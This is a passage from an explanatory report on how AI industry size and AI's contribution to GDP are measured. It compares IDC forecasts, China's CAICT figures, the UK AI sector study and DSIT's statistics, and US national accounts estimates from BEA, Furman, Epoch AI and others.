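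That information is usually available only to paying customers. The Next Platform's *IDC Makes Ebullient AI Spending Forecast Out To 2029* (2025) put the price of the IDC report behind the August 2025 forecast at $7,500. IDC's paid spending guide has sections on which products belong in each category and how the guide overlaps with IDC's other guides. Neither section appears in the press releases that journalists quote.

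With only two data points and a growth rate, people estimate the other years themselves. The Next Platform, for example, published a figure for every year to 2029 by applying IDC's 31.9% growth rate evenly, and warned that markets rarely grow so smoothly. Anyone who copies such a table without the warning could mistake its figures for IDC's own annual forecasts.

Compound growth also turns a modest disagreement about the base year into a huge one later on. IDC's two forecasts show this well because their growth rates are similar:

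| | Growth per year | 2025 ($ billion) | 2029 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 forecast, extended by one year | 29.0% | 307 | 850 |
| August 2025 forecast | 31.9% | 430 | 1,300 |
| Difference | | 123 | 450 |

The 2024 forecast stopped at 2028, so its 2029 figure assumes the same growth rate for another year. If both forecasts had grown at 31.9%, the lower one would have reached 307 × 1.319⁴ = $929 billion. The higher growth rate therefore explains only $79 billion of the $450 billion difference, and the higher starting point explains the other $371 billion, or 82%.

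When two forecasts use the same constant growth rate, the ratio between them never changes, but the gap in dollars grows as fast as the market. At 31.9% a year, the market multiplies by 16 over ten years, and a $123 billion difference in the starting figure becomes nearly $2 trillion. Market reports often look ahead that far, so two reports that both use a growth rate of about 30% can differ by trillions of dollars in their forecasts. Most of that difference may come from whether their first-year figures include servers or consulting.

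## Government counts of AI firms in China and the United Kingdom

The governments of China and the United Kingdom also publish yearly totals for their AI industries. AI has no industry code, so researchers in both countries first have to decide which companies count as AI companies, and that decision has a large effect on the total. The result can still look like an ordinary official statistic because it carries a ministry's name.

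### China's core AI industry

China's figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT estimated that the country's AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, about $177 billion, after growing 40% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). It gave shares and growth rates for three segments. Applying them to a total of exactly 1,200 billion yuan gives these amounts:

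| Segment | Share of 2025 total | Growth in 2025 | 2025 (billion yuan) | Implied 2024 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 55% | 22% | 660 | 541 |
| Foundations | 38% | 59% | 456 | 287 |
| Models and frameworks | 7% | 189% | 84 | 29 |
| Total | 100% | 40% | 1,200 | 857 |

The segments do add up to growth of 40%. The models segment nearly tripled but started so small that it contributed only 55 billion of the 343 billion yuan increase. The foundations segment contributed 169 billion, about half. Xinhua describes this segment as "foundational infrastructure", which suggests chips and computing capacity. If so, China's figure has the same weakness as a guide to demand that Gartner's has.

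Growth of 40% to 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 implies a 2024 total of 857 billion, which doesn't match what CAICT had published before. In December 2025, Global Times' *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025) gave CAICT's estimate for 2024 as more than 900 billion yuan, up 24%, and its forecast for 2025 as more than 1.2 trillion. Going from 900 billion to 1.2 trillion is growth of 33%.

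Both reports can be right if the 2024 figure was only just over 900 billion yuan. A base of 900 to 928 billion, growing at 40%, gives 1.26 to 1.3 trillion, which a press office could still describe as "over 1.2 trillion". Alternatively, CAICT may have lowered its estimate for 2024. Between December and August, the reported total for 2025 stayed at 1.2 trillion while the reported growth rate rose from 33% to 40%, as a lower base would produce. Either way, growth sped up from 24% in 2024, provided that CAICT counted the same things in both years.

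### Sales or value added

CAICT's figure probably measures sales rather than value added, though neither news report states which. *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026), a Beijing government announcement, gives "value-added output" for electronics manufacturers and "industry scale" for AI, so Chinese officials seem to use the two terms for different things.

If the figure measures sales, it probably counts Chinese chips twice, once in the foundations segment and again in the price of models and applications.

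China's National Bureau of Statistics does publish value added for a category wider than AI. Its *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) gives a 2024 total of 14.09 trillion yuan, or 10.5% of GDP. The bureau adds up 126 detailed industries from a classification it set in 2021, using data from the national economic census and other sources. The largest group is the application of digital technology (6.19 trillion yuan), followed by the manufacture of digital products (4.81 trillion). AI is not listed separately, and AI chips and software presumably fall into different groups.

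The figures for the core AI industry and the core digital economy are easy to confuse. Dividing the first by the second puts AI at 6.4% of the core digital economy in 2024, but that percentage only makes sense if CAICT's AI figure also measures value added. If it measures sales, the true share is smaller.

### The targets from 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for a "core" AI industry in its 2017 AI development plan: more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. It also set much larger targets for "related" industries, including 5 trillion yuan in 2025.

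CAICT's figure for 2025 is three times the target for that year and exceeds the 2030 target. Growth in 2024 and 2025 explains little of this overshoot, because the industry was already 2.7 times its planned size in 2023. Dividing 900 billion by 1.24 puts it at about 726 billion yuan that year, while steady growth from the 2020 target to the 2025 target would have reached 270 billion.

Most of the overshoot therefore built up before 2024. Probably the industry was already well above its target in 2020, or CAICT now counts things that the planners in 2017 did not, or both. If the industry had only met its target in 2020, it would have had to grow 69% a year to reach 726 billion in 2023 and then slow to 24% just as companies were starting to adopt large language models, which would be odd.

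Reclassifying a tenth of the 5 trillion yuan of "related" industries as core would add 500 billion yuan, more than the whole core target for 2025. The boundary is also hard to draw. China Daily (2026) reported that the output of "AI-related sectors" grew more than 30% in the first half of 2026. It named in-vehicle equipment and integrated circuits as examples, but many integrated circuits have nothing to do with AI.

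Passing the target early is therefore weak evidence of growth. The growth rates for individual segments are better evidence, since CAICT presumably used the same definitions throughout a single estimate. Even those rates may soon become harder to track, because CAICT has led the drafting of two standards, one to define the AI sector and one to identify AI companies, so that statisticians and policymakers can use the same definitions. The standards should improve later figures, but if the new definition of the sector differs from CAICT's earlier one, reported growth in the year of the change will be meaningless unless CAICT recalculates the older figures.

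### How the UK government finds AI companies

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a series of studies from a group led by the consultancy Perspective Economics. The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) describes the researchers' methods.

The researchers use language models to read company websites, news, social media and official sources and pick out companies that match an agreed list of AI activities. They then look up each company's revenue and staff in a database of company accounts and use models to estimate missing figures. They count companies that sell AI products or services, but not those that only use AI. They concede that this distinction has become harder to make because many companies now build their products on somebody else's model.

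The next step is to decide how much of each company's revenue is AI revenue, and the answer depends on which of two groups the company falls into:

- "Dedicated" companies sell their own AI technology as their main source of revenue. The researchers count all of their revenue.
- "Diversified" companies sell AI as part of a broader business. The researchers estimate from web data how many of the company's employees work on AI, and count the same share of its revenue.

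Suppose a diversified software company has 1,000 employees and revenue of £200 million, and the web data suggest that 50 of the employees work on AI. Its estimated AI revenue is then 5% of £200 million, or £10 million. If the company retitles 50 data analysts as AI engineers, the estimate doubles to £20 million, although the company has sold nothing new.

The method also assumes that an AI employee brings in as much revenue as anyone else at the company, which makes a big difference at large companies with high sales per head. For diversified companies, the study's figures for 2024 are about 55,500 AI employees and £19.0 billion of AI revenue, or £342,000 per employee, compared with £160,000 at dedicated companies. AI staff at diversified companies may really bring in twice as much, but the method would produce this kind of gap even if they did not.

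The total measures what AI companies in Britain sell, wherever their customers are. In the study's accompanying survey, 59% of the companies that answered the question on trade said they exported AI products or services. So the total is a poor guide to how much AI British people and businesses buy.

### Growth from a longer list

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 3,170 | 3,713 | 5,862 |
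| AI revenue (£ billion) | 10.6 | 14.2 | 23.9 |
| of which dedicated companies | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| of which diversified companies | 5.4 | 9.7 | 19.0 |
| AI revenue per company (£ million) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Value added (£ billion) | 3.7 | 5.8 | 11.8 |

Revenue grew 2.25-fold in two years, or 50% a year. The number of companies on the list grew 1.85-fold and revenue per company 1.22-fold. In proportional terms, the longer list accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and higher revenue per company for the rest. In 2024 alone, the longer list accounts for almost nine-tenths of the growth.

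This calculation treats all companies as alike, but they differ widely in size and revenue. Of the 2,149 companies that the list gained in 2024, 1,964 had fewer than ten employees. Companies of that size make up 70% of the list and earn 2% of the revenue. Companies with at least 250 employees accounted for £9.0 billion of the £9.7 billion increase in revenue. Their number doubled, from 159 to 320, while their average AI revenue fell from about £72 million to £64 million.

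A better test is to follow the same companies over time. The researchers found that 2,116 companies had been on the list since 2022, and that the AI revenue of those companies rose from £9.2 billion to £15.4 billion. This makes it possible to split the total increase:

| | Companies | AI revenue in 2022 (£ billion) | AI revenue in 2024 (£ billion) | Change (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list throughout | 2,116 | 9.2 | 15.4 | +6.2 |
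| Left the list | 1,054 | 1.4 | – | −1.4 |
| Joined the list | 3,746 | – | 8.5 | +8.5 |
| Total | | 10.6 | 23.9 | +13.3 |

By this measure, 47% of the growth came from companies that were on the list throughout and 53% from changes to the list. The continuing companies grew 29% a year. For the 2023 study, the researchers also chose 25 large providers to track, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and that group's AI revenue rose by about 30% in 2024. The two groups probably overlap, so their similar growth rates are weaker evidence than they seem, but 30% is a much better estimate of like-for-like growth than the headline 68%.

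Newly founded companies belong in a measure of an industry's growth, but most of the 3,746 newcomers to the count already existed. Registrations of AI companies peaked at about 650 in 2023, so fewer than 1,300 of the newcomers can have started in 2023 or 2024. Some of the older companies had begun to sell AI, and others had only begun to mention it. The researchers give both reasons for the addition of 165 large companies in 2024, including Fujitsu and the London Stock Exchange Group.

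The researchers also concede that the growth of diversified companies "inevitably includes an element of product and service relabelling", for example when a data analytics service becomes an AI service. Continuing companies can relabel too, so even the 30% may overstate new activity. Relabelling affects the revenue of dedicated companies less, because the researchers count all of it, whatever the company calls its products. That revenue fell by 6% between 2022 and 2024, although the number of dedicated companies rose from 1,909 to 3,292. All of the sector's net revenue growth since 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, was therefore in diversified companies.

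The researchers applied stricter criteria for inclusion in 2024 because so many companies now mention AI in their marketing. This held down growth in the count and may be one reason a third of the companies on the 2022 list are no longer included. But better coverage of the web gave the researchers more information about each company and may have added some they had missed.

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study* collection now covers 2022 to 2025 and belongs to a new department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Forecasters comparing the 2025 total with the £23.9 billion for 2024 should first look for the growth of companies present in both years. If the headline growth rate is again twice as high as the rate for those companies, the list of companies counted has probably grown again.

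### The June 2026 statistics

The UK government published a second set of figures, *Digital and Technologies Sector* (2026), in June 2026. It puts the 2024 turnover of 10,972 "frontier technology" companies at £237 billion, ten times the AI revenue in the sector study. The frontier technologies are AI, cyber security, semiconductors, quantum technologies, engineering biology and advanced connectivity. The release has no separate figure for AI, and the government warns against using it to estimate the size of any single technology.

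AI companies nevertheless account for much of the list. DSIT's *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics* (2026) combines the company lists from the department's studies of each technology, and its AI list uses 2024 data. If the AI list is the sector study's full list of 5,862 companies, more than half of the frontier companies are AI companies.

The two publications count a diversified company's revenue differently. The sector study counts revenue only in proportion to the company's AI staff. DSIT's *Digital and Technologies Economic Statistics* (2026), the technical report for the June release, describes a cruder rule. The official business register records turnover by enterprise, and an enterprise can contain several registered companies, so DSIT splits the turnover equally among them and counts the shares of those on its list.

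If an enterprise has four companies with a combined turnover of £400 million, and one of them is on the AI list, the June method splits the turnover equally and counts £100 million. If that company does earn £100 million and 25 of its 500 employees work on AI, the sector study counts £5 million. DSIT admits that the equal split is unlikely to be accurate and that the effect could be quite large.

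Industry codes would have been worse. When DSIT used them to approximate the whole digital and technologies sector, 61% of the companies in the chosen codes did not belong to the sector, and the codes missed 21% of the companies that did.

The June release is still useful as a check on the sector study's value added, which rose from 35% of revenue in 2022 to 49% in 2024. The June release puts value added at 30% of turnover for frontier companies as a whole. DSIT took this figure largely from the government's main business survey, whose sample covers only 3.4% of the matched enterprises in the wider sector but about half of the employees. At 30%, the AI sector's value added would be about £7 billion instead of £11.8 billion. The companies and methods differ, so £7 billion is not a better estimate, but the gap is a reason to be wary of the claim that the AI sector's contribution doubled in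 a year.

### Comparing the two countries

| | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Total for 2024 | over 900 billion yuan (about $126 billion) | £23.9 billion (about $30 billion) |
| Growth in 2024 | 24% | 68% |
| Measure | probably sales | AI share of company revenue |
| Number of companies | over 6,600 (June 2026) | 5,862 (2024) |

On these figures, China's AI industry is about four times the size of Britain's, but the other rows show why that ratio means little. CAICT estimates that China's 6,600 AI companies are 15% of the world's total, which implies about 44,000 worldwide. The 5,862 companies on the British list would then be 13% of the total, and Britain would have almost as many AI companies as China. CAICT must be using a much narrower definition of an AI company than Perspective Economics does.

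The growth rates are also hard to compare. By the headline figures, Britain's AI industry grew almost three times as fast as China's in 2024. Excluding new companies, the British rate was about 30%, much closer to China's 24%, but it is unclear how much the Chinese rate depends on additions to CAICT's list.

Dividing each total by GDP does not show which country has the more AI-intensive economy, because published reports of CAICT's figure leave out whether it measures value added or sales. In 2024, the AI sector's value added was 0.45% of British GDP, using the study's figure, and CAICT's 900 billion yuan was 0.67% of China's GDP. If the Chinese figure is value added, AI is a larger part of China's economy than of Britain's. If it is sales, and value added is about half of sales as in the British study, China's share drops to 0.33%, below Britain's.

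### What a ministry gains from a large figure

DSIT has conflicting roles because it both pays for the count and promotes the industry. On the day DSIT published the 2024 study, the UK government used the figures to pitch to investors in a press release, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. It credited "British AI companies" with contributing £11.8 billion to the economy, double the amount in 2023. According to the study, however, Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta added most to revenue and employment, and the share of companies with headquarters abroad rose from about 9% to 16%.

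Computer Weekly's *UK AI sector balloons by 85% to 5,800 companies* quotes a claim from the minister's foreword that the AI sector had grown 150 times faster than the economy since 2022. The version of the foreword on the government's website does not contain this claim. The sector's value added grew 219% in those two years, so for the claim to be true, the economy would have had to grow by only about 1.5%. The study puts the economy's growth at 4.6% in 2024 alone, before removing inflation. The minister therefore seems to have compared AI growth that includes inflation with economic growth that excludes it.

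Ministers have also used figures from companies. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged in writing that a £400 billion estimate of AI's economic benefit came from a report commissioned by Google. The government now expects £120 billion by 2030. Both figures are forecasts of what AI might add to the whole economy, so they are not comparable with the £23.9 billion. The £400 billion estimate does show that a large figure can circulate for a long time before anyone in government corrects it.

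In China the targets create a similar pressure. Beijing's city government wants its AI industry to exceed 550 billion yuan in 2026, which would be about a third of the national total if that total grew by 40% again. Officials with such a target benefit when more local companies qualify as AI companies. At the national level, CAICT belongs to the ministry responsible for the industry and has led the drafting of the standards that will determine which companies count.

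This doesn't show that the researchers inflate their figures. The British researchers tightened their criteria and disclosed the relabelling problem, and DSIT's statisticians listed what their June figures should not be used for. Companies probably distort the count more than ministries do. Describing itself as an AI company may help a firm attract investors, and one investor told the researchers of a growing awareness of "AI washing", which means adding a little generative AI to an ordinary product and selling it as something more. A count that starts from company websites is bound to include some of these firms, and a ministry that is happy with the result has little reason to look for them.

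The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which is not responsible for promoting the AI industry, plans a different approach. Its paper *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes an account of AI, compiled alongside the national accounts, that would judge companies by what they produce rather than how they describe themselves.

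## AI in the US national accounts

Unlike the British researchers, who looked for AI companies, BEA measures the whole economy. Its total includes AI that firms make, sell or invest in, but GDP has no AI line, so economists have to estimate AI's contribution from broader categories. Since 2025, their estimates have ranged from nearly all of US growth to almost none of it, largely because they are answering different questions.

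### How AI gets into GDP

Highfill and colleagues trace three simple cases through BEA's tables. In the first, a telecoms company pays a software firm $100 for a customer service application that uses AI. In the second, the company builds the application itself. In the third, a software firm rents the code generator described earlier for $25 and uses it to write $100 of custom software.

| | Industry output | Inputs used up | GDP | What appears in final spending |
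|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application bought from a software firm | $120 | $20 | $100 | $100 of software investment |
| Application built in-house | $100 | $0 | $100 | $50 of research and $50 of software investment |
| Software written with a rented AI tool | $125 | $25 | $100 | $100 of software investment |

Of the $100 the telecoms company pays for the application, the software firm spends $20 on rent, electricity and other inputs, so the firm's value added is $80 and its suppliers' is $20. The purchase counts as investment because the application is an asset that lasts.

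When the telecoms company builds the application, there is no transaction, but BEA still records $50 of investment in research and $50 in software. All $100 adds to the company's surplus, because the example assumes the company used staff and equipment it was already paying for.

The AI provider's $25 from the code generator becomes $20 of pay and $5 of surplus. If the software firm had paid $25 for a licence lasting several years instead of three months, the licence would have counted as investment and GDP would have been $125. A general move from long licences to monthly subscriptions would therefore lower measured GDP even if AI use did not change.

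These cases also show why GDP has no separate line for AI. If the application in the first two cases contained no AI, every number in those rows would stay the same.

AI services can also reach final buyers directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), by economists at the Bank of Italy, gives an example for each part of GDP. A household's ChatGPT subscription is consumption. The computing that OpenAI rents from Amazon to train a new model is investment if OpenAI books it as research. The Defense Department's use of Microsoft's cloud is government spending, and a foreign firm's use of a Google data centre in the United States is an export. But a carmaker that uses the same service to run its production line is buying an intermediate input.

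Nobody knows how AI services divide between final buyers and other businesses. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that final buyers take a large share, because few firms outside the AI industry use much AI yet. They estimate that a rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year. From this they predicted in January 2026 that sales from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment had. That looks optimistic, because their rents are quoted prices for machines that are always busy, and Gartner later estimated that AI data centre owners will earn less than half the revenue they need through 2030.

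### What an official AI account would do

BEA already publishes satellite accounts for other themes. In 2022 the marine economy came to 1.8% of GDP and the digital economy to 10.0%. These accounts can overlap. Software would belong in both the digital account and an AI account, so adding the two would count it twice.

To build an AI account, statisticians would define AI production, estimate the AI share of each product category, and then use BEA's tables to find which industries make those products and how much value they add. Suppose one category is $400 billion of custom software, and outside data suggest that 5% of it, or $20 billion, is AI. If the software industry adds 75 cents of value per dollar of sales, as in BEA's third case, AI contributes $15 billion to GDP. If the true share is 10%, the contribution is $30 billion.

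Estimating the AI share is the hard step, because every source for it has a flaw:

- Trade data mix AI chips with other chips.
- The filings of companies like Nvidia do not always separate US production from foreign production.
- Job statistics show how many data scientists an industry employs, but many of them do no AI work, so Highfill and colleagues would treat the result as a ceiling.
- The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 reported some, but it has not asked consistently since.

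Highfill and colleagues also suggest buying IDC's data on AI hardware. BEA has used IDC data before to estimate cloud services for the digital economy account. The scope of an official AI figure could therefore depend partly on one of the private estimates that people would want to check against it.

BEA's director announced in June that the agency would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora 2026). In late November BEA still listed them as planned for 2026 but had published no figures. On September 29 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and BEA now refers to the "SI economy", so the statistics will probably use that name. The order changed only the name, so they will still cover ordinary AI, but a forecaster who searches only for "AI" could miss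 them.

Arora said BEA would count data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. Highfill and colleagues had left open whether construction belongs in an AI account. If BEA includes it, the official total will rise and fall with data centre construction, as Gartner's does, but it should avoid Gartner's double counting because BEA would measure value added.

### AI's contribution to growth, before and after imports

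Until BEA publishes an estimate for AI, most economists use technology investment as a stand-in. In the best-known calculation, the Harvard economist Jason Furman found in 2025 that information processing equipment and software, which make up only about 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of that year.

Furman's calculation leaves imports in, although an imported server adds nothing to US GDP. BEA subtracts the import to cancel a purchase that it has already counted as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues took the same two categories and subtracted imports of technology goods:

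| 2025 | GDP growth (%, annual rate) | Technology investment minus imports (percentage points) | Consumer spending (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second quarter | 3.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Before subtracting imports, the first-quarter contribution was more than one percentage point. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the contribution after subtracting imports averaged around 20% of growth, although their quarterly figures imply closer to 15%.

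In the first half of 2025, growth averaged 1.6% and the net contribution was 0.45 points, or 28% of growth. The same two categories therefore account for 92% of growth before subtracting imports and 28% after. Carpinelli and colleagues also added up the value added of the industries that make computers, process data and design computer systems, and got about 40%. That figure is higher because it includes services as well as investment, but it also includes plenty of computing unrelated to AI.

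Contributions to growth are easier to interpret in percentage points than as shares of growth, which can be misleading when growth is small or negative. In the first quarter of 2025, technology investment added 0.3 percentage points while the economy shrank by 0.6%, so its share of growth was minus 50%.

Later figures show the same pattern. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported in July that Federal Reserve economists estimated the AI buildout's contribution at 0.14 points after imports and about 0.75 points before them. The economists also noted that the net effect varies a lot between quarters because imports surge in some and not in others.

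The most striking case so far is the third quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The first estimate had been 3.4%, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) had reported a 37.4% rise in investment in computers and related equipment. But *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, found that computer and software investment added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. Chinn used BEA's revised data, in which both amounts had gone up. By this accounting, AI hardware and software together added roughly nothing to the fastest growth in a year.

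Chinn's subtraction is probably too large. Some of the semiconductors went into cars and phones, and some AI chips count twice as imports because they enter the United States, go to Mexico to be built into servers, and then come back. Even so, imports still offset part of AI's contribution to GDP, because investment in computers and net imports of computers have both risen to about $400 billion a year.

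### Nvidia's missing exports

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives a better reason to think that the import correction goes too far, arguing that GDP leaves out most of what Nvidia earns from designing chips. In its example, Nvidia pays a Taiwanese contractor $10,000 to make a chip. While the chip is still abroad, Nvidia sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000, and a US data centre owner then buys it inside a server for $50,000.

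Nvidia's American staff and patents added $30,000 of the $50,000 price, and foreign firms added the other $20,000. US accounts should therefore record $50,000 of investment, $50,000 of imports and $30,000 of exports, which would add $30,000 to GDP. But the chip never crossed the US border on its way to the server maker, so customs officials have no record of an export. Nor did Nvidia sell a licence, which would have counted as an export of intellectual property. The accounts therefore record only the investment and the imports, which together add nothing to GDP.

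BEA confirmed to Epoch AI that it does not have the data to record such sales. Taiwan's statisticians do follow the international rules and leave Nvidia's margin out of Taiwanese GDP, so no country's GDP includes it.

Epoch AI estimates that the gap has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, using the operating income that Nvidia books in the United States as a proxy for the missing value. If that is right, the average contribution in the table above rises from just under 0.4 points to almost 0.7. Epoch AI also projects that the gap could approach two points a year by the end of 2028, but this assumes that Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially.

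Goldman Sachs had reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It started from company revenue and subtracted price increases, imported inputs and foreign sales of equipment made abroad. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman estimated AI had added $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, while official GDP included only $45 billion, or 0.1 points.

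Nvidia's profits do appear in gross domestic income (GDI), which measures the same economy by adding up pay, profits and taxes. In principle, GDI should therefore have grown faster than GDP. It did, but only slightly, growing 4.4% against 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 and 2.3% against 2.2% in the second. This is weak support, because GDI has large errors of its own. Epoch AI notes that GDI was 0.9% below GDP in early 2026, even though it includes income that GDP misses.

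The gap could also mislead forecasters. International guidelines updated in 2025 call for countries to count sales like Nvidia's as exports, and BEA took five years to adopt the previous update. When it adopts this one, US exports and GDP will rise even if chip production does not. BEA would normally revise earlier years too, but anyone who compares a new figure with one published before the change will see a jump caused by the new method.

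### The economy without the boom

All these contributions are accounting figures that show which categories of spending grew, but not what would have happened without AI. The workers, electricity and money that went into data centres could have gone into something else.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the difference. He first measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data centre construction exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the excess was 1.3% of GDP. He assumed that 75% of it went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. He then compared the model's economy with and without that spending.

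Furman estimated that the boom raised GDP by about 0.3%. This almost exactly matches the domestic part of the spending, so the knock-on effects roughly cancelled out. People who earn money from the boom spend some of it, but the extra demand also leads the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher, which discourages other investment. When Furman added the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the effect doubled to about 0.6%.

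The 0.3% is a difference in the level of GDP, not a growth rate. It built up over slightly more than two years, so it amounts to less than 0.15 points of growth a year. The quarterly figures for 2025 are annual rates, and they have to be converted into levels before the two can be compared. An annual rate of 1 point for a single quarter raises GDP by about 0.25%, so the three quarters in Carpinelli and colleagues' estimates add (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.2) ÷ 4, or slightly under 0.3%, in nine months.

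Furman's estimate is lower for the same length of time because he excludes software, counts only spending above the old trend, and lets interest rates respond. Neither result contradicts his 92% figure, which described what happened to demand in two quarters.

Spending can also stay at a record level and add almost nothing to growth. If the excess levels off at 1.6% of GDP, the level Furman expects at the end of 2026, GDP will be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 than it would have been without the boom. That is only 0.15 percentage points more than the boom's effect now, spread over more than two years. If the boom ends and the share price gains disappear, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a percentage point in the year after.

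AI seems to be displacing other activity. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction of commercial and industrial buildings other than data centres and power plants fell 13% after adjusting for costs. Rainey also blames data centres for a fall in home building. Some of this would have happened without AI, because inflation above the Federal Reserve's target would have kept interest rates up anyway.

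Estimates that include the effect of rising share prices need even more care. Pantheon Macroeconomics, quoted by Fortune (2026), attributed nearly a fifth of the 2.2% growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI capital spending. It added 0.3 points for extra spending by households whose technology shares had gone up. Together these make up about a third of growth, and PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported the same share in August. But the 0.3 points include restaurant meals and holidays that shareholders bought because expectations of AI profits had raised share prices. A forecaster who wants to know how much AI people are using should leave out the 0.3 points.

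### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts a service at the price someone pays for it. If one person pays $20 a month for a chatbot and nine others use the free version, consumption rises by $20. Serving the nine might cost the AI developer $10 of rented computing. That adds $10 to the cloud company's value added and subtracts $10 from the developer's, so GDP stays the same. The nine people may get a lot of value from the chatbot, but none of it appears in GDP.

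BEA records only part of companies' in-house use of AI. It counts software that companies write for themselves, as in the worked example, but estimates the value mainly from what the software cost to produce, since nobody buys it. If an AI tool lets the telecoms company write the same $50 of software with half the staff time, BEA will record closer to $25 of investment in current dollars. When a company's employees use its own model to answer customers or write reports, BEA has no sale or new asset to record.

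Researchers at Brookings argue that national accounts understate AI partly because it is often intangible capital. They propose an index that combines surveys with usage data from AI providers. They also propose separate accounts for AI capital, AI services and the time households spend using AI.

Quality change is the biggest of these problems, at least in the arithmetic. This example applies two price indexes to invented numbers for one standard AI task, such as summarising a long contract:

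| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI | $100 | $150 |
| Price of one task | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Tasks done | 100 | 600 |
| Real output, using a price index for AI (100, then 25) | $100 | $600 |
| Real output, using an index for all software (100, then 102) | $100 | $147 |

Spending grew 50%. With the right index, output grew 500%. With an index for software in general, which rose 2%, it grew 47%.

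BEA is closer to the last row than to the one above it. It has a quality-adjusted index for packaged software and since 2023 has used quality-adjusted prices for cloud computing, but it has no index for AI. The general software index may be moving in the wrong direction. Federal Reserve staff note in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that software prices have risen and that new AI features may be part of the reason. If a vendor raises its price by 10% because its product now has a good AI assistant, an index that misses the improvement will record the increase as inflation.

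*AI在GDP统计中的位置在哪里?* (2026), a Chinese repost of a brief by the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), reports that in 2024 and 2025 US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year, computing capacity by more than 200%, and quality-adjusted AI output by more than 2,000%. Each year, spending therefore multiplied by about 2.4, capacity by 3 and output by 21, so the implied price of a unit of AI output fell by almost 90% a year (2.4 ÷ 21 is 0.11). More computing accounted for only a factor of 3 in output, and the other factor of 7 came from getting more out of each unit of computing.

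These numbers depend heavily on the choice of price index. Dubach's results imply that model prices fell by about 70% a year. With that index, the same spending would mean output grew eightfold instead of 21-fold. Output rose sharply with either index, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Usefulness has probably grown more slowly than either estimate of output, because much of the extra output goes to tasks that people didn't think were worth paying for at the old price.

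A better index would also raise GDP by less than these growth rates suggest. PIIE puts AI's own GDP at roughly $250 billion in 2025, which is under 1% of the US total. When the buyer is a business, the correction mostly moves real value added from one firm to another. If BEA decided that the $25 code generator now does twice as much work, the AI provider's real output would double, but so would the software firm's real AI inputs, and the software firm's real value added would fall to match. Total GDP would rise only if the custom software got better or if customers got more of it. The correction matters most for AI that households, governments and foreign customers buy directly.

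### Evidence on productivity

AI's effect on other businesses should eventually appear in productivity, or output per hour worked. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that the effect on the whole economy is small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They do expect large and lasting productivity gains in the long run. They also find that AI developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output, and that demand from data centres has raised some prices enough to push up overall inflation.

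Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, was not surprised by the finding and also expects the gains to come. Furman already sees a small increase, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves the increase out of his estimate.

Studies of separate industries find more:

- Since the arrival of generative AI, productivity in the information sector, which includes software and data processing, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026).
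- Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed study, find that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth. But a few industries account for most of the national pickup, and AI use explains little of it.
- Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, link AI to higher productivity and to less use of labour and other inputs. The productivity result weakens when they change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

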